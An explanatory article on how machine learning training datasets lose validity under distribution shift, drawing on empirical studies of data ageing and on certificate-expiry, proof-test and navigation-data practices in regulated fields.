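# How long a machine learning training dataset stays valid under distribution shift

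## What it means for a training dataset to be valid

Developers build a machine learning model by fitting it to a training dataset, a collection of recorded cases that usually include the correct answers. The fitted model then produces answers for new cases. This works only to the extent that the new cases resemble the recorded ones, and the resemblance tends to weaken as the world changes after data collection ends. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift, or dataset shift. How long a dataset stays good enough matters most when a safety claim depends on it, because the claim can become false even if nobody changes the dataset or the model.

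Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether its shoppers will find a product on the supermarket shelf. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that, starting in mid-March 2020, the accuracy of a metric for how many items shoppers find fell from 93% to 61%. Customers had begun to stockpile toilet paper, wipes and eggs, but the model relied on several weeks of shoppers' reports from before the rush. Instacart's engineers cut the training data to the last ten days at most and ran the model every hour instead of every three. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

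The 93% and 61% may be the share of orders filled, not the share of predictions that came true. Instacart's chief technology officer told VentureBeat that the share of ordered items being found had dropped by nearly 30%, which is close to the 32-point drop Vanian reported, so both may describe the same measure. Later accounts have also confused the details. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a reason to doubt how long an assessment of an AI system holds, but it describes a model that suggests replacements, while the original report concerns predictions of availability.

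A training dataset is valid for a given use, requirement and date if a model trained on it meets the requirement on the cases that the use presents at that date. Instacart's February records remained a true account of February, and an economist studying shopping before the pandemic could use them today, but by late March they were no longer a good guide to what was on the shelves. The model trained on Instacart's ten-day window scored 85% in June, which was adequate for anyone who needed 80% but not for anyone who needed 90%.

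The intended use is hard to state completely. Engineers of automated vehicles judge data against an operational design domain, a description of the weather, places, times of day and traffic in which the vehicle should function. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that any such description stays coarse, since nobody can list every property of an open road that might matter. The requirement also has to name the right measure. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) gives an example with 100 test cases, 10 of them positive. A classifier gets 85 of the 100 right, an accuracy of 0.85, but catches only 5 of the 10 positives. A dataset could therefore be valid under a requirement on accuracy but useless under one on missed disease.

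### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for what the model receives about a case and y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in it between an old source of data and a new one. To say more than "something changed", one has to take the distribution apart. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, set out the two equivalent ways of doing so:

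P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how common each input is, P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with a given answer. The kinds of shift differ in which of these change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a phone app that names dog breeds might be trained on summer photographs. In December its users send dim pictures taken at dusk, but the correct label for a poodle is still "poodle". A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still be correct after the shift. Real models learn it well only where they had plenty of examples, and González and colleagues describe the damaging case, in which inputs that were rare in the training data later become common.

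Label shift, also called prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change or global drift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, more people have influenza in January than in July, but its symptoms are the same in both months. Label shift doesn't change the share of true cases a fixed classifier catches, because that share depends only on what true cases look like, but it does change what an individual prediction means. Suppose a patient's symptoms imply a 30% chance of influenza when 10% of patients have it. If 30% of patients have it, the odds before seeing any symptoms rise from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. The patient's own odds rise by the same factor, from 3:7 to about 1.65:1, so the chance of influenza is now about 62%. A model that still reports 30% is far too low, but Bayes' theorem gives the correction once the new frequency is known.

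Concept shift, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. The inputs need not change at all. If a clinic lowers the blood-sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes, the correct diagnosis changes for some patients even though their readings stay the same. Similarly, the right price for a house can change while its rooms, floor area and street do not. Brecker and colleagues recount how the property company Zillow bought homes at prices from an algorithm that nobody had adjusted to a changing market, then closed the business in November 2021 after losing $304 million. González and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system. No method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the correct answer, and the remedy has to include new labelled examples.

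Real events seldom fit only one type of shift, and the type depends in part on what the developers chose to record. VentureBeat lists the time, the day of the week and details of the item among the inputs to Instacart's model. Toilet paper on a Tuesday morning was the same input in February and in late March, but the correct prediction had changed, which is concept shift. If the inputs had also included a live count of the packets on the shelf, much of the same event would have been covariate shift, because the counts would have been unusually low but their relationship to the correct prediction would have stayed the same.

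*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. González and colleagues give an example in which positives and negatives occupy input ranges that never overlap, so a change in their frequencies meets both definitions. Identifying the type of shift usually requires knowing what caused it.

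### How the change arrives

Kulkarni and colleagues note that the changes that cause a model to decay can be sudden, gradual or cyclic. Each kind of shift described above can follow any of these patterns.

When change is sudden, as at Instacart, a dataset's age is a poor guide to its validity, since records three weeks old were already out of date. Gradual change is easier to plan for but also easier to overlook. Abrecht and colleagues mention sensors that degrade with age, changing fashions and new technologies. They give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on one of these datasets would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian.

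When data changes with the seasons, an old dataset can become useful again. Data from last winter may suit this January better than more recent data from September, and a dataset that covers a whole year already includes the seasonal cycle. A test set from a single season can mislead people who treat it as evidence about every season.

Adversary-driven change differs from other kinds of shift because it is a response to the model. Once a bank blocks one pattern of fraudulent payment, fraudsters try others and keep using whatever gets through. New cases then collect where the model is weakest, so the average rate of past decline probably understates future decline. Retraining does not end the process, because fraudsters can probe the new model for weaknesses too.

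### Four things that can expire

Developers normally split their records into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well the model performs. An assessor may then issue a certificate based on that measurement. The training set, test set, model and certificate can all go out of date, but not necessarily at the same time.

A training set has expired when a new model trained on it could no longer meet the requirement. A deployed model can fail well before then. In the influenza example, the old records still accurately show what influenza looks like. Only the model's probabilities are out of date, and correcting for the new frequency fixes them. Instacart similarly reports, in a later account of the pandemic, that its models needed many observations to adapt. Its engineers therefore adjusted the thresholds that decide which products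 customers see, which they could do without retraining any models.

The test set stops being valid when a score on it no longer estimates performance in use. Kulkarni and colleagues observe that developers routinely draw the test set from the same source as the training set, assuming that both represent the data the model will receive in the clinic, and that this assumption often fails. A certificate may carry an end date, as certificates in many regulated fields do. It lapses on that date even if nothing has changed, and it can remain in force after the facts it was based on are no longer true. Brecker and colleagues report that early approaches to assessing AI systems required the data distribution to stay the same after the assessment, a condition they consider hardly applicable in practice.

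Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, provide unusually clean evidence that these objects age separately. CoNLL-2003 is a standard dataset for programs that pick out the names of people, places and organisations in text. It consists of Reuters news articles from 1996 and 1997, and its test set comes from December 1996. Liu and Ritter built a second test set of the same size from Reuters articles of December 2020 and labelled it in the same style. They then trained more than 20 models on the old training set and scored each on both tests using F1, which combines the share of names found and the share of answers that were right into a mark out of 100.

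| Model | Test set from 1996 | Test set from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF (an older recurrent network) | 91.00 | 72.57 |
| RoBERTa-Base (a pre-trained transformer) | 92.08 | 93.13 |

If a buyer requires a score of 90, both models pass on the old test, about one point apart. On the new test, RoBERTa still passes comfortably, although its labelled training data were over 20 years old, while the other model fails by more than 17 points. The old training set was therefore valid in 2020 for only one of the two training methods, so a claim about a dataset's validity has to state the training method too.

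However, RoBERTa's developers had already trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text from as late as 2019, so it did not depend on 1990s text alone. When Liu and Ritter rebuilt another tagger's language component using news from 2016–2019 instead of text from 2011 or earlier, its relative loss on the new test shrank from 5.72% to 1.43%. They also deliberately kept the old labelling conventions, so the definition of a name did not change. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that old labels can stay valid when the inputs change, but it did not test concept shift.

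### A running example

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to warn its staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The developers trained the model on patient records from 2022–2024 and tested it on records held back from the same years. Its measured sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, was 0.88. The requirement is 0.80, which leaves a margin of 0.08, so the model could miss eight more of every 100 patients with sepsis and still meet the requirement.

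How much shift that margin can absorb depends heavily on the kind of shift. Under label shift, if the share of patients with sepsis falls from 5% to 2%, sensitivity stays at 0.88 and the hospital still meets its requirement. But if the model also raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis, the share of alarms that are genuine drops from about 32% to 15%, which the staff will notice.

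Covariate shift can use up the margin, but in this example the shift has to be large. Suppose sensitivity is 0.92 among patients under 75 and 0.76 among older ones, and a quarter of sepsis cases are in the older group, which gives the overall 0.88. As the hospital's patient population ages, overall sensitivity falls towards 0.76, reaching 0.80 when the older group makes up three quarters of the cases.

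Suppose the hospital now adopts a broader definition of sepsis that adds 16 cases for every 100 that met the old criteria, and the model catches 30% of the added cases. It then catches about 93 of 116 cases, or 0.80, and the margin is gone, even though the patients, their records and the model's alarms have not changed. The drop would not show up on the old test set, where the labels follow the old criteria and the model would still score 0.88.

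## How certified systems limit the life of safety evidence

If an assessor had certified the hospital's sepsis model before the definition of sepsis changed, the certificate would still be in force afterwards. Safety evidence about valves, smart cards and aircraft databases also goes out of date, and the people responsible for it have three main ways to limit the harm. They can put an end date on a certificate, so that an old assessment does not stand indefinitely without review. They can repeat a test, which limits how long a hidden fault goes unnoticed. Or they can replace data on a schedule, so that users do not keep relying on outdated facts. Nobody designed these methods for training datasets, so the assumptions behind each one about why evidence goes out of date matter.

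### End dates in AI and medical device law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, or a safety component of one. They also include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement. Article 44 limits how long certificates for these systems are valid when they are issued by notified bodies, which are organisations authorised under EU law to assess products.

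According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate is valid for the period it indicates, up to five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems. The provider can ask for extensions, each up to the same maximum, but the notified body must first re-assess the system. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. Article 44 does not link either maximum to the age of the training data or to how fast the field of use changes.

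The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates from which the high-risk requirements apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. A four-year certificate issued on the first of those dates would run until December 2031, so experience with renewals is still years away. Apart from special provisions for public authorities, a system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment model put on the market in 2026 could therefore stay outside them for as long as its provider does not significantly change its design, however old its training data become.

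Few Annex III systems will need a certificate. Under Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas check their own systems, without a notified body. Providers of biometric systems may choose to do the same if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body. The standards are late, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them. The four-year limit therefore applies mainly to some biometric systems, and not to a model that scores loan applicants, for example, which has no certificate under Article 44.

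The sepsis model would probably count as a medical device in the EU, which would put it under both Annex I and the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Article 44 closely follows that regulation's wording, including the five-year maximum. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the limit for medical devices. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written in early 2026 because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, describes the plan. Certificates would generally have no end date, although a notified body could still set one on justified grounds. Notified bodies would review and audit periodically, according to risk, and could still suspend or withdraw a certificate or narrow the purposes for which a device may be sold.

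The Commission's reason is cost. Its evaluation indicates that the present rules have made devices safer, but that compliance costs are high and often disproportionate, and that delays hold back innovation and burden smaller manufacturers in particular. For a surgical suture that has not changed in 20 years, compulsory recertification every five years would produce a lot of paperwork and very little new information.

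The problem with removing the end date is that it shifts the burden of acting from the manufacturer to the notified body. Manufacturers would no longer have to bring fresh evidence to renew a certificate, which would continue until a notified body found a reason to end it. Much would therefore depend on how often the body checks and what it examines. The proposal would also make some of the information the body relies on less frequent or slower to arrive. Manufacturers of the higher-risk classes of device now send a safety report every year. According to the UK government, they would instead send one in the first year and then every two years, unless the balance of benefit and risk changed significantly. The deadline for reporting serious incidents would rise from 15 to 30 days, though the shorter deadlines for deaths, serious deterioration of health and threats to public health would stay.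 The memorandum acknowledges that incidents will take longer to identify as a result.

Incident reports are a poor way to notice that a model's training data no longer fit. When the sepsis model misses a patient, staff may see only a late diagnosis, and some diagnoses have always come late. A periodic review could catch the problem if it included recent patients, and a review every two years would catch it sooner than recertification every five. A notified body might also treat dependence on ageing data as a justified ground for an end date. But the memorandum's summary mentions neither possibility, and whether the reform weakens or strengthens control over such a model would depend on what reviewers do.

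The five-year limit remains for now. The UK government expected the EU to adopt the regulation in the second quarter of 2027, and certificates under Great Britain's own scheme still last at most five years. The proposal would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The Omnibus has already removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), so Article 44's five-year limit may cover even fewer systems before any certificate expires.

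### Security certificates and better attacks

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and databases, now limits how long its certificates last. A laboratory tests the product against a stated list of security requirements, and a certification body issues a certificate that other member countries recognise. According to *Certificate validity* (2021), a procedure of the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), certificates used to last indefinitely unless the certification body withdrew them. Buyers therefore had no way to judge whether a certified product was still suitable. Under a resolution that took effect on 1 June 2019, certificates are valid for five years by default.

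The procedure states that certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict how methods of attack will develop, so the technical facts don't imply any particular length of validity. The five years are what the procedure calls administrative validity, which determines how long a product stays on the public list of certified products and its evidence stays out of the archive. The Board considered five years a good balance between the needs of certification bodies and businesses, and it can set a different period for particular kinds of product.

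The results are consistent with an administrative rule. sec-certs, a website that tracks these certificates, lists an Oracle database and an NXP smart card controller that both received certificates on 24 June 2021 and both moved to the archive on 24 June 2026. Attacks on databases and smart card chips are very unlikely to have improved at the same rate.

Common Criteria is useful for thinking about datasets because of a procedure called re-assessment. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) defines it as a new vulnerability analysis of an unchanged product, done because attacks have changed. Suppose that a smart card resisted every attack a laboratory tried in 2021, and that researchers have since found an easier way to read secrets from the chip's power consumption. The card has not changed, but it may no longer resist attack. The laboratory keeps every earlier result that still applies and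 repeats the vulnerability analysis at the original level of rigour, with new penetration tests where necessary. It may also need new evidence that the maker's development site is still secure. A successful re-assessment extends the certificate by another five years.

The Board keeps this apart from maintenance, in which the certification body accepts that small changes to a product have done no harm to the original assurance. Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the first certificate. A product can therefore collect several approved updates and look well cared for, although nobody has tried a new attack on it in years. (Rules that start from a change to the product are a separate subject.)

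EU law provides for re-assessment under the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the certification body sets how long each certificate is valid based on the product's characteristics. It needs the national authority's prior approval to set a period longer than five years. The holder can request a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, when the product or something else that affects its security has changed, or to have the product tested against current attacks. The certification body can also open a review for other justified reasons.

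An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), sets out what happens after a re-assessment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later end date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The amendment also updates the technical documents that laboratories must follow, including one on rating attacks against smart cards. Any re-assessment that starts after the update must use the new versions, so a laboratory cannot pass an old card merely by repeating the original tests.

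The annex on re-assessment applies where there is "a need" to assess a changed threat environment, but it doesn't specify how much attacks must improve before that need arises. Somebody has to notice the change and request a re-assessment. PSA Certified, a security scheme for chips and connected devices, relies even more on judgement. Its *Certificate Validity* states that certificates do not expire and that readers should assume confidence in them diminishes with time. The scheme recommends that holders consider renewal every year and respond to intelligence about new vulnerabilities. This avoids an arbitrary expiry date, but a buyer who reads only the certificate cannot tell whether its evidence is still current, a problem Common Criteria tried to end in 2019.

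### Repeated tests for hidden failures

An end date gives little guidance on how often to check for problems. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment such as alarms and emergency shutdown systems, has a simple way to calculate this for physical faults. A shutdown valve on a gas pipeline, for example, stays open for years, and if it sticks, nobody finds out until it fails to close in an emergency. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and they look for it with a periodic check called a proof test.

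Let r be the valve's failure rate, in failures per year, and T the time between tests. Assume that r is constant, that the test reveals every failure, and that technicians repair the valve at once and leave it as good as new. At a time t after the last test, the probability that the valve has already failed is 1 − e^(−rt). When rt is small, this is very nearly rt. The probability therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to rT just before the next. Its average is half the peak:

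(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ rt dt = rT/2

This average is the valve's unavailability, the chance that it cannot close if an emergency happens at a random moment. Suppose the valve fails once per hundred years of service, so r = 0.01 per year, and technicians test it every year. Its unavailability is then 0.005, equivalent to about 1.8 days a year without protection. Testing it every six months would halve that figure.

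Real tests miss things. Operators do not like to shut down a pipeline, so they may move the valve only part of the way. That shows whether it is stuck, but not whether it would seal tightly once closed. Let c be the test's coverage, the share of the failure rate that comes from faults the test can reveal. Faults of those kinds arise at rate cr and last until the next test, so they contribute crT/2. The remaining faults arise at rate (1 − c)r. They last until someone renews the valve completely, which happens every L years, so the same argument with L in place of T gives (1 − c)rL/2. Adding the two parts gives

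average unavailability ≈ crT/2 + (1 − c)rL/2

The sum counts twice the case in which both kinds of fault are present, but the error is negligible if both probabilities are small. In this invented example, r is 0.01 per year throughout, and average unavailability must be no more than 0.01.

| Share of failures the test can reveal | Time between tests | Time between full renewals | Average unavailability |
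|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | Not needed | 0.0050 |
| 90% | 1 year | 15 years | 0.0120 |
| 90% | 1 month | 15 years | 0.0079 |
| 90% | 1 year | 10 years | 0.0095 |

With perfect tests, the valve uses half of its allowance. With 90% coverage and renewal every 15 years, it fails the requirement. Of the 0.0120 total, 0.0075 comes from the tenth of the failure rate that the test cannot detect. Monthly tests bring the valve back within the limit, but only earlier renewal or a better test can bring the total below 0.0075.

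The approximation for small probabilities is fairly harmless because it errs on the cautious side. If rT reaches 1, so that the operator expects about one failure between tests, the formula gives 0.5 where the exact average is 0.37. The assumption of a constant failure rate is more questionable. It means that a valve in its tenth year is no more likely to fail in the next month than a valve in its first. If valves wear out, the rate rises with age, and a value of r measured on young valves will underestimate the failure rate of old ones.

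Engineers who install two valves in series also have to ask whether one cause could disable both. Such shared failures are close to the norm for software, because every copy of a model is identical. A new definition of sepsis would affect every hospital using the same model on the day that hospital adopted the definition. A monthly run on the old test set would not detect the change. The formula is useful for a dataset only if someone can find a test that detects such changes.

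### Replacing navigation data every 28 days

Aviation replaces its navigation data on a fixed schedule. An aircraft's flight management system holds a database of airports, routes, radio beacons and approach procedures, all of which change from time to time. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires countries to introduce important changes on common dates 28 days apart. This schedule is called AIRAC, for aeronautical information regulation and control.

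When a country plans a change of operational importance, such as altering the approach to a runway, ICAO's *Annex 15* (2018) requires the change to take effect on one of a set of common dates if it involves work on charts or an update of navigation databases. The country's information service must send out the details at least 42 days before that date so that they reach users at least 28 days before it, which leaves time to redraw charts and rebuild databases. The Annex recommends at least 56 days' notice for large changes, such as a new runway at an international airport. Once the change takes effect, the country must not change the information again for at least 28 days, unless the circumstance is temporary and will not last that long.

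Some changes cannot wait for the next database cycle, such as a sudden runway closure, a failed beacon, or volcanic ash drifting across a route. For these, the service promptly issues a short notice called a NOTAM, which pilots read alongside the database. A database can therefore be wrong about a runway two days into its cycle, with a NOTAM to correct it. If nothing changes at an airport, the database can remain entirely accurate about it long after the cycle ends.

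According to ICAO's page about the schedule, the 28-day cycle is meant to ensure that pilots, dispatchers, air traffic controllers, flight management systems and charts all have the same information, not to estimate how long aeronautical data stay true. Two aircraft using different versions of an approach could be more dangerous than two using the same slightly old one. An ICAO (2026) meeting paper from May still describes the cycle as an essential foundation, although countries are moving from printed publications to digital data sets.

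Replacing a database on time does not guarantee that it is complete, either. NAVBLUE's *Omitted Notification Bulletin* (2026), published in July, lists items missing from the database supplier's August cycle. The company had left out the limits for some satellite-guided approaches at a South Korean airport while it waited for the authorities to clarify them, and it had left out a whole approach at a Canadian airport. Omitting an approach is probably safer than including a wrong one, because a crew will use another approach if one is missing but may fly a wrong one if it is in the database. The date on a database shows when the supplier compiled it, but not whether it contains a particular entry.

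The system depends on the authority that moves a route also announcing the move weeks ahead, with exact coordinates. Machine learning developers rarely get such notice, though a few distribution shifts are known in advance. A hospital knows when it will adopt a new definition of sepsis or switch to a new laboratory analyser, and it could hold such changes to agreed dates and tell the model's developer beforehand. But no one could have told Instacart in February 2020 that customers would empty the shelves in mid-March.

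### When the hazard comes from the world

Replacing a worn valve works because the new one is not worn. A dataset's files are the same after ten years, and a model retrained on them will have the same blind spots. Renewing a dataset therefore helps only if it adds new records that are correct under present conditions. Aviation gets such records from the authority that changed the conditions, but the hospital would have to wait for new patients and pay clinicians to label their cases.

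Re-assessment under Common Criteria is the existing practice that best matches this kind of hazard. It is based on the premise that the product has stayed the same while the world has changed, so it focuses on testing the old product against current conditions. For the sepsis model, this would mean labelling recent patients under the current definition and measuring sensitivity again. Repeating the original test would not show the hospital that its margin had gone. Article 44 of the AI Act also requires re-assessment before a certificate can be extended, but what that involves is set by the Act's general assessment procedures.

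An end date is still useful because it limits how long a dataset can go without review. It cannot replace triggers for earlier review, because attacks, epidemics and changes in definitions can happen at any time. An assessor who sees a serious change in the second year should not wait until the fifth to act. Aviation already uses a fixed cycle for ordinary changes and immediate notices for urgent ones. Deciding how long the ordinary cycle should be for a dataset is harder. The Common Criteria board declined to derive a period from technical facts because it could not predict what attackers would do, and the same argument applies to a fraud model. It applies less well to a hospital whose patients grow slightly older every year, where past records may show the dataset's validity declining steadily enough to support a specific period.

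## How fast training data lose value in practice

Researchers estimate how fast training data lose value by training a model on the early part of an archive of dated records and testing it on later parts. Some express the lost value as an amount of data, some as points of score lost per year, and others plot the model's error against the time since training. The reported rates range from a half-life of a few months to no decline over more than a decade. This range comes partly from differences between fields and partly from differences in what each method measures.

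### What old data are worth in current data

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) estimate how much current data would train a model as well as an old dataset does. They first train a model on the old data and test it on current data. They then train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples of current data and plot its error against sample size, which gives a learning curve. The old dataset's equivalent size is the amount of current data at which this curve reaches the old model's error. Its effectiveness is its equivalent size divided by its actual size. If 100 MB of old text gives the same error as 50 MB of current text, the old text has an equivalent size of 50 MB and an effectiveness of 50%.

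Even unlimited old data can be worth only a limited amount of current data. In a hypothetical example, a shop wants to know how often customers accept a substitute for a missing product, and the rate has risen from 50% to 60%. Unlimited old records would give exactly 50%, which is wrong by 10 percentage points. An estimate from n current records is wrong only by chance, with an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / n. At n = 24 this is 0.01, the square of 10 percentage points, so 24 current records are as accurate, by this measure, as unlimited old ones.

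With a limited number of old records, the shop has both problems. Its average squared error is 0.01 + 0.25/n, which gives these equivalents:

| Old records | Current records that would do as well | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 69% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 23.4 | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 24 | 0% |

After the same change in customers' behaviour, the smallest dataset loses less than a third of its value, while the largest ones lose nearly all of theirs.

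Valavi and colleagues prove the general result for models that learn a whole probability distribution. They measure error by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the test cases, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Some events are unpredictable, so even a perfect model cannot get below a floor, the entropy H(P₀) of the current distribution P₀. A model trained on unlimited data from an earlier time t learns the earlier distribution Pₜ exactly. Its cross-entropy on current data is

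H(P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ Pₜ)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The learning curve for current data keeps falling towards H(P₀), so it must reach the old model's error at some finite dataset size.

This argument holds only if the model learns something from the old data that is no longer true. Under pure covariate shift, a model that only predicts the answer from the input could learn as much from unlimited old data as from current data, if the old data covered every input and the model was flexible enough.

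Valavi and colleagues measured how fast text loses value using Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. They divided the text by date, trained separate models to predict the next word on samples of 1.25 million to 40 million words from each period, and tested them on text from the other periods. Each model was a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 45 million parameters. The text lost half its value in roughly seven to eight years, meaning that 100 MB of it was then as useful for training as about 50 MB of current text.

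Reddit also became harder to predict as it grew and its users discussed more topics, so even models trained on current text made larger errors in later years. Someone looking only at a chart of error over time would wrongly attribute part of this increase to the age of the training data. Equivalent size avoids this mistake because it compares old and current data on the same test.

The measure is least precise for fairly fresh data. A change of 0.1 in cross-entropy moves the estimate by about 5 MB where the learning curve is steep, but a similar change moves it by about 50 MB where the curve flattens out. For August 2017, some recent datasets came out as worth more than the same amount of current text, which the definition does not allow. A validity period of a year or two would therefore be based on the least precise estimates.

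### Half-lives by topic

A dataset's half-life is the time it takes to lose half its effectiveness. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) estimated it for individual Reddit forums by fitting the curve e^(−μt) to effectiveness after t years, which gives a half-life of (ln 2)/μ. The estimated half-life was 2.8 years for hockey, 3.0 for world news, 4.6 for politics, 12.8 for technology and 67 for relationships. For Reddit as a whole it was 8.2 years, close to the figure from the other experiment.

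The fitted half-life for the history forum was 169 years, but the archive covered only about 12 years, in which the researchers observed very little decline. The estimate depends on data losing the same proportion of their value every year, which nobody can yet check over such a long period.

The politics forum data show that assuming a steady decline can mislead even over short periods. Text from October 2012 lost most of its value around 2015, and its value was lowest in February 2016, as the American presidential election approached. A half-life of 4.6 years spreads this drop evenly over the whole period, so a developer who relied on it would have expected too much decline in 2013 and 2014 and too little in 2015. The value of hockey data also rose and fell with the season, so the measured value depended partly on the month of the test.

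Valavi and colleagues suggest that the number of new events explains some of the differences between sports. The basketball forum's data had a half-life of 3.7 years, and each National Basketball Association team played 82 games a season. The football forum's half-life was 6.9 years, and National Football League teams played 16 games. But baseball's half-life, at 5.7 years, was longer than basketball's even though baseball teams played 162 games. The researchers attribute this to longer playing careers, which may be right, but it is hard to predict a half-life from a description of the field.

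### Points lost per year

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measure ageing in points of score. They keep the test set fixed and change the year of the training data, so that a harder test in one year does not look like ageing. Let S(a→b) be the score on data from year b of a model trained on data from year a. They calculate

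D(a→b) = −[S(a→b) − S(b→b)] × sign(a − b)

The term in square brackets compares the model with one trained on data from the test year. The sign term is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer, so that a loss in either direction pushes the slope of the graph the same way. For each test year, the researchers plot D against the training year and fit a straight line. The average slope of these lines is the temporal degradation score, which measures the points lost for each year between training and test.

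One study fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on labelled examples) for each of eight tasks and measured how much performance fell per year. The drop was 7.72 F1 points a year for identifying an American politician's party from a tweet, and 5.46 for identifying which of three news organisations published an article. For predicting the star rating of a Yelp restaurant review, it was only 0.26, with little sign of a trend. News summaries fell by 1.38 points a year on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries. This yearly drop was larger than the gap between the three best published systems at the time, which was less than one point.

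On the party task, most of an old model's decline came from its outdated training data. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43 points. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on the same 2020 test. About 13 of the 43 points were therefore lost because the task had become harder even with current data, and training on new data would recover only the other 30.

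Some of the 30-point loss may come from label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. If label shift did contribute, correcting for the new party frequencies might recover some of the loss without new labels.

The published slope of 7.72 also averages the losses from testing on newer data and on older data. In the scores above, using old training data lowered the score on the newer test by about 5.9 points per year of age. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, which is 9.1 points lower per year of separation than the model trained on 2015 tweets. Only the first figure applies to a developer with an ageing dataset, so 7.72 probably overstates the risk for this task.

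### Error against model age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, do not compare old data with new. They define a model's age as the time since training and divide its error at that age by its error at the start:

relative error at age d = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ is the training date, so a value of 2 means the error has doubled. The researchers tested four standard model types on 32 datasets. For each of the 128 model-dataset pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each with one year of training data, a random training date and a random model age. They report degradation in 91% of the pairs.

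The 91% figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation. A small rise after three years and a sudden tenfold rise might both count.

The choice of data also limits what can be concluded from the figure. Fifteen of the datasets concern flight delays at American airports and eleven concern share prices. The other six cover delays at four outpatient facilities and the weather in Basel. Storms can delay flights at several airports at once, and share prices tend to move together, so the 128 trials are far from independent. Squared error is also a questionable measure for raw share prices. If a price doubles and the model is still off by 2%, the squared error quadruples.

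In another respect, the choice of datasets and models makes ageing look milder than it often is. Vela and colleagues used only datasets with several years of complete records and no abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, and only models that predicted well at first. These criteria would have excluded a dataset like Instacart's in March 2020.

"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" argues that ageing is separate from drift, although drift often triggers it. The data looked stable, and the models were trained at random dates, which should reduce the influence of any particular period. Two models could also age very differently on the same dataset. Ridge regression, a form of linear model, stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network began to fail after about one.

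This is good evidence that ageing depends on the model as well as the data, but it does not show that a model can age without distribution shift. Without retraining, a model is a fixed rule from inputs to answers. If the joint distribution P(x, y) is the same at age d as it was at training, the rule's expected error must also be the same, so a systematic rise in error means that the distribution has changed. Choosing training dates at random does not remove this change, because each test still takes place d days after training. The quantity to be predicted can also look smooth on a chart while its relation to the inputs changes.

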